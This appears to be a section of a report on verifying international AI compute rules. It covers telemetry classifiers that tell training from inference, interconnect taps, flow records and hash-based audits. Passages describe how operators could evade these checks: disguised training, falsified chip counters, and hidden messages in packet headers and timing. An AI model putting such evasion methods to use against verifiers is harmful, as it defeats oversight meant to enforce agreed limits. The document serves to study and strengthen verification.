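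## Can power and utilisation readings tell training from inference?

The last section's limits apply only to the amount of hidden computation, but some rules also depend on its kind. The draft treaty of 2025 would restrict large training runs and allow inference, so a verifier would have to recognise training on chips that the operator says are serving users. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that separates training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, using readings that NVIDIA's chips already produce. The detection rate can fall below half when the operator knows how the classifier works and disguises the training. The reported accuracy also holds only if the chips' readings have not been falsified.

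### How training and inference draw power

In each training step, the accelerators run a batch of data forwards through the model to get its predictions, then work backwards to calculate how each weight should change. They all pause at the same time to exchange results, so the cluster's power rises and falls in the regular rhythm described earlier.

A language model answers a question in two phases. First the chip reads the prompt. It can process all of the prompt's tokens (words or fragments of words) at once, which keeps the arithmetic units busy and causes a burst of power. Then it generates the answer one token at a time. It has to fetch the model's weights from memory again for each token, so the arithmetic units are idle much of the time and the power settles at a lower, steadier level. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) finds this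 steady power draw on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips and argues that its cause is not specific to them.

Patel, Choukse and colleagues measured the power use of training and inference in Microsoft's Azure cloud for *POLCA*, a 2023 study of how many extra servers could safely share a power supply. During training, power changed by up to 37.5% of the supply's capacity within two seconds, compared with at most 9% during inference. In a 50-megawatt cluster, those swings would be up to about 19 and 4.5 megawatts. Individual prompts caused sharp bursts, but prompts reached different servers at different times, so the bursts mostly cancelled out across the cluster. Inference power also rose and fell over the day with the number of users. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) summarises the study's finding that training left only about 3% of the power capacity spare, while inference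 left about 21%.

These differences are averages over ordinary operation, and some have become less reliable. Operators now smooth the power draw of training, which can remove its regular pattern from meter readings. Jiang, Garrigus and colleagues (2026) report in *Exploration of LLM Workload Reliability based on di/dt Effects and Voltage Droops* that inference can also create power oscillations, large enough to threaten the reliability of cloud GPUs. Some operators also process prompts on one group of chips and generate answers on another. A chip that only processes prompts has no lower-power generation phase, so its power draw may look more like that of training.

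Rahman and Tajdari tested how closely inference can also resemble training in the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it fetches from memory. On an H100, they ran 286 configurations that did no training, and 101 fell within the range typical of training. Processing prompts in a 32-bit format matched training almost exactly. A classifier therefore cannot rely on a single measurement of the chip's activity and has to use how readings change over time.

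### Earlier classifiers

Researchers identified programs from power readings before anyone applied the idea to rules on AI. Copos and Peisert used the power draw of whole racks to look for misuse of scientific computers, such as cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier reached up to 97% precision (the share of its identifications that were correct) and 95% recall (the share of cases it found).

Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues (2021), in *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, applied the same idea to an IBM server whose built-in power readings were too coarse to use. They put two external meters between the server and the wall socket and took 200 readings a second while the server ran standard scientific programs. A simple classifier matched each stretch of readings to the most similar labelled recordings. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 98% for one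 version of the programs and 85% for another that divided the work differently. The server ran one program at a time, always from a known set, and used only its CPUs. The experiment shows that readings from an external meter can be used to recognise familiar programs, but it didn't involve AI or an operator trying to hide something.

The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge (2022) applied classifiers to readings from a large shared computer. Rahman and Tajdari cite it as evidence that such readings can separate machine learning from other computing when nobody disguises the work, and they add disguised workloads in their own study.

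### The 2026 study

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses nine readings from NVIDIA's management software: the chip's power draw and temperature, how busy its processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, the clock speeds of the processor and memory, and how much data the chip sends and receives over its link to the rest of the server. The software records each reading once a second without noticeably slowing the chip. None of the readings contains the model's weights or training data.

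The researchers collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200:

| Type of work | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 | Image classifiers, language models with up to 70 billion parameters |
| Disguised training | 421 | Twenty families of disguise |
| Inference | 352 | Language models, speech recognition, image generation |
| Other | 185 | Scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, video, idle chips |

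They cut each run into overlapping windows, usually of 30 seconds, and calculated 166 features for each window. Some features describe levels, such as average power. Others describe change, such as whether the pattern of power use repeats at regular intervals, how quickly memory use grows, or how often the chip switches between busy and idle.

The classifier is a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, such as whether the power varies by more than a certain amount, and then makes a prediction. The researchers fitted 400 trees, each to a different random selection of the labelled windows, and combined their predictions into a probability that the chip was training. They tested the classifier only on runs that weren't used to fit it.

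Across all the data, the classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training. Five-second windows worked almost as well as thirty-second ones.

A verifier would also need the classifier to work on chips it was not fitted to. When Rahman and Tajdari fitted it to eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, accuracy stayed above 99%. This depended on fitting it to varied hardware. Classifiers fitted to a single consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre chips, which is worse than guessing.

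### Disguised training

An operator that wanted to hide training would try to make it look like other work. Rahman and Tajdari tested such disguises over five rounds. In each round they devised new disguises, tried them against the current classifier, and then refitted the classifier with the disguised runs included.

A classifier that had seen only ordinary work performed very unevenly. It missed one disguise completely and caught others every time. After refitting, the classifier detected every disguise it had seen. The more informative test left one family of disguise out of the fitting data and then checked whether the classifier recognised it:

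| Disguises left out of the fitting data | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Built without access to the classifier | 95.2% on average, 59% for the hardest family |
| Training spread over several GPUs (part of the group above) | 99.6–100% |
| Built with access to the classifier | 43–87% |

The 95.2% average gives equal weight to each of the 18 families of disguise built without access to the classifier. A determined operator would choose the disguise most likely to succeed, so the 59% figure is a better guide to what it could achieve if it could identify that disguise. Anyone with a copy of the classifier can do so by experiment. Disguises built with such access escaped detection up to 94% of the time before the classifier was refitted.

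Rahman and Tajdari compare this last case to a developer that infiltrates the regulator and steals the classifier, and they call it a disaster scenario. Under an international agreement, it might be the normal case. Each side would want to inspect the devices and software that the other installs in its data centres, and a side that can inspect the classifier can also experiment on it. Rahman and Tajdari have published their own classifier so that others can try to defeat it. A verifier could keep the final version secret and let the operator inspect only the equipment that collects the readings, but the operator would then have to accept accusations based on software it had never seen.

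Training on several GPUs was much easier to detect, which is encouraging because compute thresholds target runs that use thousands of chips. The GPUs exchange data at every step, which leaves a regular pattern in each chip's readings even if the chip is only moderately busy. However, the largest test used eight GPUs in one server. Rahman and Tajdari expect training across many servers to be distinctive too, but have not tested it.

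### What the classifier takes for granted

All nine readings come from the chip and its driver, so an operator that can alter them could hide training without disguising the workload, by replaying readings from a chip that was serving users. Rahman and Tajdari assume that hardware prevents this, but Kimpson and colleagues point out that the necessary protections for on-chip counters do not yet exist.

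The assumption is more realistic for a cloud company that monitors its customers, because the company owns the machines and reads the counters, while the customer controls only the software it runs. A cloud company could use the classifier to find customers who train models while claiming to do something else, including customers who split a large run between several companies to keep each part below a reporting threshold. The regulator would still have to trust the cloud company.

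Rahman and Tajdari used an external meter only to check the power readings of one desktop GPU, an RTX 5080. They connected the computer to a smart plug and compared 13,571 pairs of readings over 49 runs. For ordinary work, each extra watt reported by the GPU corresponded to about 0.97 extra watts at the wall, so the GPU's sensor tracked changes in its own power well. The meter also captured power used outside the GPU, which the GPU's readings missed. This was 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts for some disguises that kept the CPU busy. A meter on the server might therefore expose some disguises that the chip's counters don't reveal. The study didn't test a classifier that used only the external meter. The closest evidence is Kimpson's experiment with a current-measuring coil on a single H200.

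The test conditions also differ from those in a large data centre. The runs averaged less than three minutes each and took about 65 hours in total, whereas a large training run lasts for weeks or months. Some of the features describe how memory fills up in the first 30 seconds, which would help only if the verifier was watching when the job started. The disguises used standard AI software, and an operator able to write its own low-level programs for the chip might produce better ones. Rahman and Tajdari tested only NVIDIA chips and report no tests with power smoothing.

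A device needs at least two readings per cycle to measure a regular cycle, so one that takes a reading every second can follow only cycles of two seconds or longer. Much of the fluctuation in Choukse and colleagues' training trace is faster than that, although it may still affect the spread of the readings.

### False alarms

A false-positive rate of 3% sounds low, but a large data centre does a great deal of honest work. If the operator runs 10,000 honest jobs and the classifier wrongly flags 3.06% of them, the verifier gets about 300 false alarms. How many of the alarms are real depends on how common hidden training is:

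share of alarms that are real = *s* × *d* / (*s* × *d* + (1 − *s*) × *f*)

Here *s* is the share of jobs that are hidden training, *d* is the share of hidden training that the classifier detects, and *f* is the false-positive rate. With the study's overall figures for *d* and *f* (98.9% and 3.06%), 10,000 jobs would give:

| Hidden training jobs | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
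|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 306 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 10 | 306 | 3% |
| 100 | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 989 | 275 | 78% |

In the study, more than 97% of the alarms were correct, but 62% of the runs were training. A verifier would mostly use the classifier on chips that the operator has declared for inference, where nearly all the jobs should in fact be inference. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) reports that inference now uses more energy than training in large deployments, so there could be a very large number of these jobs.

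An alarm is therefore weak evidence that an operator has broken a rule, but could be a good reason to look more closely. Suppose the verifier can re-run parts of about 300 jobs, and 10 of the 10,000 jobs are hidden training. A random selection would include one of the ten about a quarter of the time. The flagged jobs would probably include all ten, or about four if the classifier detected only 43% of them. Even with four, inspecting the flagged jobs would find about 14 times as many hidden training jobs, on average, as inspecting random ones.

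The verifier could also raise the probability threshold at which the classifier gives an alarm. To get only ten false alarms from 10,000 honest jobs, it would need a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Rahman and Tajdari explain that the threshold can be adjusted, but they do not say how much training the classifier would still detect at that rate.

The calculation treats each job as one decision, but the study's error rates apply to 30-second windows, and a chip produces 2,880 of those a day. If errors were spread evenly, the classifier would flag about 88 windows a day on a chip doing no training, and more than 1,200 on a chip running training that it detected 43% of the time. The verifier could easily tell the two chips apart by looking at whole days.

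Errors are unlikely to be spread so evenly, because a program that looks like training for one minute will probably look like it for the next minute too. In the worst case, the classifier would always flag 3% of honest programs and never flag the rest, and the verifier would still have its 300 false alarms however long it watched. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Rahman and Tajdari don't report how the errors are distributed between runs.

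The 3% false-positive rate may also be wrong for a real data centre. It comes from 537 runs of honest work, and Rahman and Tajdari note that these did not include inference for many users at once, which is the main business of many AI data centres. A verifier would need to measure this rate on that kind of work before relying on any of these numbers.

### Does training use three times the energy?

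Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy use will always distinguish training from inference. Inference requires only a forward pass through the model, while training also requires a backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations. Training should therefore use three times as much energy per token as inference, and developers cannot disguise this difference without giving up the update to the weights.

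A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 billion operations to process a token in inference and 42 billion in training. A verifier can use this difference only if it knows the number of tokens, and a power meter measures only energy. If a reading corresponds to 10^18 operations, the chip may have trained on about 24 million tokens or processed about 71 million for users. An operator that wants to hide training can therefore declare 71 million tokens of inference.

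The ratio of three is also a ratio of operations, and it may not hold for energy. During text generation, a chip uses much of its energy to fetch weights from memory. An A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory can read about 2 trillion bytes a second, so it needs about 7 milliseconds to fetch the 14 gigabytes of weights of a 7-billion-parameter model in 16-bit format. If it draws 300 watts and serves a single user, each token takes about 2.1 joules. At half its peak speed and its full 400 watts, the same chip can train on a token in 0.27 milliseconds, using 0.11 joules. In this rough example, generating a token takes nearly 20 times as much energy as training on one.

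The result reverses when the chip serves many users together, because each time it fetches the weights, it can use them for every user. With 64 users, generation would use about 0.03 joules per token, less than a third of the energy for training. The ratio of training energy to inference energy therefore depends heavily on how the operator runs inference. It should be closest to three when the chip is processing prompts, since both that and training keep the arithmetic units busy.

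A verifier that knew the model, the number of tokens and the number of users served together could estimate how much energy honest inference should need. Re-running some of the work, as described in the last section, would make the estimate more accurate, and the verifier would then not need a general ratio. The classifier's success doesn't prove the energy argument either. Rahman and Tajdari's version for practical use first separates AI from other work, then training from inference. The second step excludes average power and other absolute levels and uses the pattern of the readings over time, partly so that an operator can't escape detection by imitating the power level of an inference chip.

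The energy argument is more convincing as a claim about cost. If a disguise makes training ten times slower, the operator needs ten times as many chips to finish in the same time. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that this would make disguises uneconomic for frontier models, though they did not measure the cost at that scale. The cost would be lower if the chips spent the rest of their time on work the operator wanted done anyway.

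### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning combines training and inference. The developer gives the model a set of problems, the model writes several answers to each, and a program or another model scores the answers. A training step then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, and the updated model starts on the next set of problems.

Physically, writing the answers is inference. The chip reads a prompt with a burst of power, then generates text token by token at a steady draw, just as it does when serving a user. If a chip writes answers for four minutes and then updates the weights for one, about 80% of its 30-second windows will contain only inference. A classifier would be correct to label those windows as inference, even though the chip is helping to train a model.

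The two activities can also take place on different chips, with one group of accelerators only generating answers while a smaller group updates the weights. Only the smaller group would show the usual signs of training. The larger group would look like chips serving users, except that its activity might not rise and fall with users' daily routines. It would also have to receive new weights regularly, which might show up in its network traffic.

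The rule has to specify whether generating answers during reinforcement learning counts as training. If it does, a verifier cannot enforce the rule by classifying power readings, because the same computation is permitted when it answers a user and restricted when it is part of training. If it doesn't, an operator could do much of its reinforcement learning without counting it towards a compute threshold. None of the 867 training runs that Rahman and Tajdari describe is reinforcement learning, so their classifier's accuracy on it is unknown.

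### Measuring model size and spare capacity

*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) checks a different property, the size of a model during inference. A customer who pays for a large model might want to know that the cloud company has not substituted a smaller one, and a regulator might want to enforce a maximum size.

The method uses detailed counters of the chip's arithmetic and memory accesses. Larger models multiply larger matrices and load more data, so the counts limit the model's possible size. According to the paper's code (sept-usc's *Wave* on GitHub), the verifier searches for a model that would break the size limit and still produce the observed counts. If no such model exists, the operator passes. The tests used limits 25% above or below the model's real size and included attempts to hide a large model by splitting its calculations into smaller pieces.

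Rahman and Tajdari put *Wave*'s accuracy at 87 to 93%, but they report that collecting the counts makes a program take 13 to 54 times as long. With that slowdown, a verifier could test occasional samples but could not monitor chips continuously. *Wave* does not test for training, and it works only if the counters give true readings, as does Rahman and Tajdari's classifier.

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*. They suppose the operator may have altered both the chip and its server, so the verifier cannot trust what either reports. Instead, the verifier sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer. If the chip is busy with something else, the two jobs compete for the same circuits and the answer comes late. Each puzzle contains a fresh random number, like the challenges sent to a meter.

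Three of the four tests use calculations that occupy different parts of the chip. One searches for an input whose hash falls below a target, another runs a long chain of calculations that cannot be done in parallel, and the third multiplies large matrices, as AI models do. In experiments on an H100, the matrix calculations took longer when a larger language model was running at the same time. These tests need to run continuously to be informative, so they use noticeable power and slow down legitimate work.

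The fourth test checks the chip's memory. The verifier fills part of it with random data that cannot be compressed. At unpredictable times, up to two minutes apart in the experiments, it asks for a hash that depends on this data and a new random number. An operator that needs the memory for a large model has to move the random data to the server's main memory, which the chip can reach only over a slower link. With 60 gigabytes of random data on an H100, this delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds, which is easily enough to detect. A 72-billion-parameter language model did not fit beside the data and caused a detectable delay.

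The memory test barely slows the chip's other work, but its 60 gigabytes take up three-quarters of an 80-gigabyte H100's memory. It would therefore suit chips that are supposed to be idle better than chips serving a large model to users. On idle chips, it could back up a power meter's reading, which is also most useful when the operator declares little or no work.

All four tests show how busy a chip is, not whether it is training. Monfared and colleagues ran the tests alongside inference, and an equally demanding training job could cause the same delays. The researchers leave the choice of time limits to future work, so they report no rates of false alarms or missed detections.

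An operator could also answer the puzzles on a different GPU. Small differences in rounding can show which model of GPU did a calculation, but not which individual GPU. Monfared and colleagues accept that an operator may use another GPU of the same model. This is a serious gap for a verifier that wants to account for every chip, because an undeclared H100 could answer the puzzles while the declared one trains. The verifier would need a separate way to establish where the answer came from, such as controlling the network connections between the chips.

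## What does traffic between chips reveal about their work?

Unlike power meters, interconnect monitors can reveal which chips are working together. Chips that share a job have to exchange results, and each way of dividing the job produces its own pattern of traffic. A verifier can measure how much data crosses a link, record which chips exchange it, or inspect its content. The amount of data and the chips exchanging it can show that a group is working together and sometimes how the job is divided, but only the content can show which model the group is running.

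### From the chip to the edge of the building

An AI data centre contains several networks, and the fastest links are closest to the chips.

| Link | What it mostly carries | Can a verifier add a monitor? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator to its own memory | Weights and intermediate results | No, they share a package |
| Between accelerators in a server or rack | Parts of calculations within a layer | Only with the manufacturer's help |
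| Between servers, racks and pods | Gradients, activations, cached state | Often, if the link is optical |
| To storage | Training data, saved checkpoints, model weights | Often, if the link is optical |
| Out of the building | Prompts, answers, commands, files | Yes |

The first two kinds of link are hard to reach partly because they are packaged with the accelerator or proprietary, like NVLink, which joins NVIDIA's accelerators to each other. They are also very fast, at around a terabyte a second by Baker and colleagues' figures, compared with around 100 gigabytes a second for the links between servers, which use more open standards and replaceable parts.

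Cankaya (2026) explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that passive splitters can tap an optical fibre without interrupting the link, but copper has no equivalent. On the newest copper links, a signal can arrive with about a thirty-thousandth of its original power, so a tap would have to reconstruct it and send it on. One option is to modify the switch chip to copy some of the traffic, but only the switch's manufacturer could do this. The other is to adapt a retimer, a device that cleans up and repeats the signal, but this would delay every message by 60 nanoseconds or more. Cankaya expects either option to need at least a year of development before manufacturing could start.

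The copper-linked groups are getting larger. NVIDIA already joins 72 accelerators this way and plans groups of 576. Google's pods use optical fibre as well as copper, but the fibres are hard to tap because they carry light in both directions at once and have little signal strength to spare. A pod can contain more than 9,000 accelerators, so a whole frontier training run could take place inside one pod without sending any traffic through a tap between pods.

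Even ordinary fibre can be difficult to tap. A splitter that diverts 10% of the light weakens the main signal by about half a decibel, which Cankaya expects to cause measurably more link failures across a large data centre. Diverting 5% is safer but gives the tap a weaker signal to read. Many short links use multimode fibre, a cheaper type that usually cannot tolerate even a 5% loss. Replacing the optical parts on one level of the network would cost about 1% of the price of the data centre, or 0.1% if the operator ordered the right parts from the start.

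The traffic leaving the building is much easier to handle because there is so little of it. Cankaya estimates that a pod of 256 NVIDIA GPUs serving a language model at full capacity would send out 385,000 tokens a second. At 250 bytes for each token and its packaging, this comes to 0.77 gigabits a second. The pod's links to other pods could carry about 205,000 gigabits a second, more than 250,000 times as much. Cankaya estimates that taps at the edge of the building would cost less than 0.01% of the cost of the data centre, compared with 0.3 to 0.5% for taps on the storage network and 0.2 to 1.5% for taps on the optical links between accelerators.

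A bandwidth monitor needs less equipment than a tap, since network cards and switches already count the bytes that pass through each port. But the operator controls those counters, so an independent monitor would need its own splitter and receiver. Measuring the brightness of the light wouldn't show how much data is passing, because an optical link transmits all the time and fills the gaps with idle signals.

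### Counts, connections and content

Suppose a trusted counter records 10 gigabytes leaving a server in an hour. If the server has no other connection, its chips cannot have sent more than that to the rest of the cluster, which rules out any job that needs heavier traffic. Proposals to limit bandwidth rely on this. The timing of the traffic can provide a little more information, because regular bursts suggest training, much as regular swings in power do. But the count doesn't show where the data went.

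Flow records show which chips exchanged data. A flow is a series of messages between the same two endpoints, and a flow record lists their addresses, the start and end times and the number of bytes. With these records, a verifier could find out whether 1,024 chips were working as one group or as 16 groups of 64. The difference matters for rules on large training runs, although the records prove only that data moved between the chips, not that it was part of a training run. The operator assigns the addresses, so a verifier that distrusts them needs to know which physical cable each message passed through.

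Only a tap collects evidence of the traffic's content. That evidence can prove that specific data crossed a specific link at a certain time, but the verifier has to repeat a calculation to prove that it produced the data.

### How training produces traffic

Developers can divide a training job between accelerators in several ways, and each requires different exchanges of data between the chips. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the amounts of data exchanged for a small language model with 128 million parameters on eight GPUs. Each training step covers 524,288 tokens, which the GPUs process in 16 smaller batches.

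In data parallelism, every accelerator holds a copy of the whole model and processes different data. At the end of the step, the accelerators combine their gradients, the numbers that show how each weight should change. There is one gradient per parameter, so:

data to combine = number of parameters × bytes per gradient

With two bytes per gradient, this is 256 megabytes. The amount that crosses the cables depends on the method. In a common one, the *N* accelerators form a ring and each sends its neighbour 2(*N* − 1)/*N* times the total size of the gradients. With eight GPUs, each sends 448 megabytes.

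Pipeline parallelism puts different layers of the model on different accelerators. Each one finishes its layers and passes the results, called activations, to the next. During the backward pass, a set of gradients of the same size travels the other way. The size of each transfer is:

sequences in the batch × tokens per sequence × numbers per token × bytes per number

In the example, this is 32 × 1,024 × 768 × 2 bytes, or about 50 megabytes. Each accelerator exchanges data only with its neighbours, so the traffic forms a chain.

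Tensor parallelism divides the calculations inside each layer, so the accelerators have to combine their partial results before they can continue. This usually takes four exchanges per layer for every batch, two on the way forward and two on the way back. For a whole step, the figures of Avesani and colleagues give:

| Method | Exchanges per step | Data per step |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 1 | 0.26 GB |
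| Pipeline parallelism | 32 between each pair of neighbours | 1.6 GB between each pair |
| Tensor parallelism | 768 | 39 GB |

Large training runs combine these methods and put the heaviest traffic on the fastest links. According to *MonkeyTree* (2026), tensor parallelism produces the most traffic, but it stays on links within a server, such as NVLink. Gradients dominate the remaining traffic, which crosses the data-centre network, producing 7.5 times as much as the pipeline for a Llama model and 29.4 times as much for a GPT model. In the example above, the pipeline produces more because the model is so small. A model with 70 billion parameters would have 140 gigabytes of gradients to combine in every step. A verifier may therefore be unable to monitor the heaviest traffic, but the links it can reach carry the gradient exchange, which is the traffic most characteristic of training.

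### Expert routing and cached state

Many recent language models use a "mixture of experts". Some of their layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. If the experts are on different accelerators, each token's data has to travel to the chosen experts and the results have to come back. Suppose the model represents each token with 8,000 16-bit numbers and sends it to eight experts on other chips. Each such layer then moves 128 kilobytes in each direction per token. Every accelerator may exchange data with every other, and the amounts vary with the router's choices, so the pattern is less regular than a chain or a ring. This pattern appears in both training and inference.

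Inference produces a distinctive traffic pattern when the operator processes prompts on one group of servers and generates answers on another. While reading a prompt, a model stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache. The first group has to send this cache to the second before the second can start generating the answer. If a model has 80 layers and each stores 2,048 16-bit numbers per token, the cache takes up about 0.33 megabytes per token, or 1.3 gigabytes for a 4,000-token prompt. These transfers go mainly in one direction and start when prompts arrive, not at fixed intervals.

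Heavy traffic doesn't prove that chips are training. Cankaya reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek spread one copy of its model over four servers to process prompts and over 18 to generate answers. *RAPID-LLM* (2025) points out that inference largely repeats the communication patterns of training's forward pass, so activations passing along a chain of chips could come from either training or inference.

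The exchange of gradients is a better sign of training. Copies of a model in a data-parallel training run have to combine a set of gradients as large as the model at every step, whereas copies that serve users don't need to exchange data with each other. But if the whole training run fits inside one pod, the gradient exchange stays on the pod's internal links, where the verifier may have no monitor.

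### Reconstructing a training run from flow records

Training is unusually easy to recognise because its traffic repeats. Traffic in an ordinary cloud data centre is predictable overall but random in detail, whereas *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026) describes training traffic as predictable in detail too, because the order of the calculations determines when each transfer takes place. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) analyses a record of 256 A100s training a model with 18 billion parameters. Transfers competed for the same links in 65,870 cases, but these cases involved only 1,488 different combinations of transfers and links, so each combination occurred about 44 times on average.

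Companies that rent out accelerators already use this regularity to find out why a job is running slowly, since they often cannot look inside the customer's software. Since October 2024, engineers at one large platform have used a diagnostic system that works from network flow records alone. It first groups the flows by training job, then identifies how each job divides its work, and finally reconstructs the training timeline.

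Chips that exchange data, directly or through other chips, probably belong to the same job. Pairs that pass data back and forth many times per training step are probably neighbours in a pipeline, and chips that exchange larger amounts once per step probably hold copies of the same part of the model. The time between these larger exchanges is the length of a step. A verifier could use these patterns to estimate how many chips a run used and how many steps it took.

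In *SkeletonHunter*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2025) use this regularity to find network faults. Training traffic keeps to a small set of paths through the network, which they call the traffic skeleton. Their system works out the skeleton and concentrates its checks on those paths. It located network failures with 95.7% accuracy, and the monthly failure rate fell by 99.1% after engineers fixed 98% of the faulty components. The 95.7% measures only how well the system finds faults, not how often a verifier could recognise training or tell one way of dividing it among chips from another.

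Both systems also work with customers who want their jobs to run well. An operator trying to hide a training run could send dummy data between exchanges, divide the gradients into irregular pieces, or delay some transfers so that they looked like cached state moving between inference servers. These tactics would slow the training or use up bandwidth, but neither system was built to handle them, so a verifier can infer little from the systems' success about how well the method would work against such an operator.

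A verifier with only byte counts would find reconstruction harder. Modern networks use adaptive routing, which spreads each chip's traffic over many parallel links. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) shows that the links leaving a switch then carry almost equal amounts, and engineers treat any imbalance as a sign of a fault. The verifier could learn from these equal counts how much traffic left a group of chips, but hardly anything about which chip sent it or where it went. If a switch has 32 of these links, a tap on one would capture about 1/32 of each large transfer. If the operator left adaptive routing on, though, the total would be easier to estimate, because the verifier could measure a few links and scale up.

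### Why counts cannot identify a model

The size of a transfer depends on the dimensions of a calculation, not the values in it. If a developer replaced novels with the same number of tokens from chemistry papers, the accelerators would exchange the same number of bytes at the same points in each step. Two models with the same architecture but different weights would also produce the same traffic. Byte counts therefore can't identify a dataset, a particular model or what someone means to do with it.

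Transfer sizes don't fully determine the size of a model either. A gradient exchange of 256 megabytes could come from 128 million parameters at two bytes each or 64 million at four. The 50-megabyte transfer in the pipeline example would be the same size with 64 sequences of 512 tokens instead of 32 of 1,024. If the operator declares these settings, a verifier can check that the traffic is consistent with them, but traffic from an undeclared job with the same dimensions would be too.

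In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya argues that such totals are too coarse for many of the rules states might want, such as allowing only approved models or forbidding certain uses of them. The hardest violation to find would be an operator secretly using an approved model for a forbidden purpose, because the amount and pattern of traffic could be identical to those of permitted use. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies every piece of AI work, which requires the verifier to have the content of the traffic.

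Encryption hides a message's content but leaves it roughly the same length, sent at the same time, and the network still needs a readable address to deliver it. Byte counts and flow records would therefore remain useful unless the operator also padded the messages or sent dummy ones, but a tap would collect only unreadable data.

When traffic is encrypted, the operator could in many cases store the keys and hand them over for a confidential check once they were no longer in use. This doesn't work with trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that keep their keys secret even from the machine's owner. Unless the keys were saved, nobody could decrypt the recorded traffic later. NVIDIA plans to extend this protection across its processors and NVLink. Cankaya notes that Google, Amazon and AMD do not encrypt the links between their accelerators, and that most frontier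 AI work still runs on unencrypted internal networks. The two sides might have to agree to switch off such protection on monitored links.

### Recording now and checking later

A verifier can't simply copy the content, because much of it is secret. Storage would also be a problem, since a tap on a link that carries 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds. Cankaya and colleagues avoid the confidentiality problem at the edge of the building by giving the verifier only hashes, the short fingerprints described earlier. Finding different data with the same hash is practically impossible, so the operator can't change its account of what crossed the link once the verifier has the hash.

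Cankaya's system overview follows one request through a system of this kind:

1. A user's prompt enters the monitored group of servers, and the answer leaves over the same link. The tap receives both as part of a continuous stream that also contains files, commands and other users' requests.
2. The tap computes a hash for each group of data packets without interpreting them. It sends the hashes out over a fibre that splits in two, so the operator and the verifier receive identical copies, and each notes the time of arrival.
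3. The operator computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, which confirms that the tap is sending nothing else.
4. The operator keeps the original data and writes a list of what each range of hashes represents, such as the answer to a certain prompt.
5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator loads the matching data, the list entries and the details needed to repeat the work into an isolated facility inside its own data centre.
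6. Separate computers, each trusted by a different party, check the data against the hashes, reassemble the request and re-run the model. They also check whether the work followed the rules. A result leaves the facility only if they all agree.

If the operator can't produce data that matches a hash, it has failed the check. A re-run that gives a different answer is less conclusive. The operator may have lied about the work, but a wrong setting or a technical fault could also be the cause, so the parties need an agreed way to investigate. If the computers disagree with each other, nothing is released and the disagreement has to be investigated.

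The storage this requires seems manageable. At Cankaya's estimate of 0.77 gigabits a second, a pod of 256 GPUs would produce about 8.3 terabytes a day, or 3 petabytes a year, before any compression. With one 32-byte hash per megabyte of traffic, the verifier would receive only about 270 megabytes of hashes a day from the pod.

The number of hashes the verifier must check depends on what the operator is trying to smuggle out. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes in 16-bit format. If the operator mixed it into 90 days of the pod's output and labelled it as answers to users, it would make up only about 0.002% of the traffic. Checking 300 random pieces of that traffic would have less than a 1% chance of finding any of the model. A 95% chance would take about 160,000 checks, so they would have to be automated. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of pieces of work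 a day.

### Hidden messages at the edge

An operator could also hide data where the hashes don't cover it. Every packet begins with a header, which contains the address and some fields that the sender can fill almost freely. The exact timing of packets can also carry a message. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose replaces the free fields with random numbers and controls when each packet leaves. If either side chose the random numbers, it could hide messages in them, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two.

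Cankaya roughly estimates that an operator could still get about 100 bits a second past such a gateway, though nobody has tested this on real traffic. At that rate, sending the 14-gigabyte model out of the building would take about 35 years, but the operator could send out about a megabyte of text a day, enough for a long book. The gateway would be much better at stopping an operator from removing a secretly trained model than at stopping it from using the model inside the building and sending out short answers.

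Messages into the building are harder to control because users can write anything in their prompts. Cankaya and colleagues accept that an operator could hide instructions for its chips in those prompts.

### Taps inside the data centre

To find undeclared work while it is running, the verifier would also have to monitor traffic inside the building. For inference, Cankaya suggests drawing the monitored boundary around a pod of a few hundred accelerators. Activations and cached state stay inside the pod, so the taps have to handle only prompts, answers, files and commands. In a training run that spans many pods, gradients have to cross those boundaries, so the verifier must either draw one boundary around all the chips in the run or tap the links that carry the gradients.

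Taps on the storage network would record when the chips load a model, read a dataset or save a checkpoint. Cankaya thinks the taps could probably hash all this traffic because it comes in bursts. In DeepSeek's storage system, the traffic averages about 3 gigabytes a second and peaks at about 40, so several pods could share the same hashing processors.

The links between accelerators carry too much data to process in full, so Cankaya proposes sampling them. Every link would have a splitter, and an optical switch would connect one randomly chosen splitter at a time to the processors. The operator could not predict which link the switch would choose next. For the pod of 256 GPUs, a sample of 0.01% of the traffic would be about 20 gigabits a second. Even a small sample could be informative, because one set of gradients depends on all the data in a batch and can therefore serve as a fingerprint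 of that part of the training run. The verifier would re-run the declared step and compare the results with the sample.

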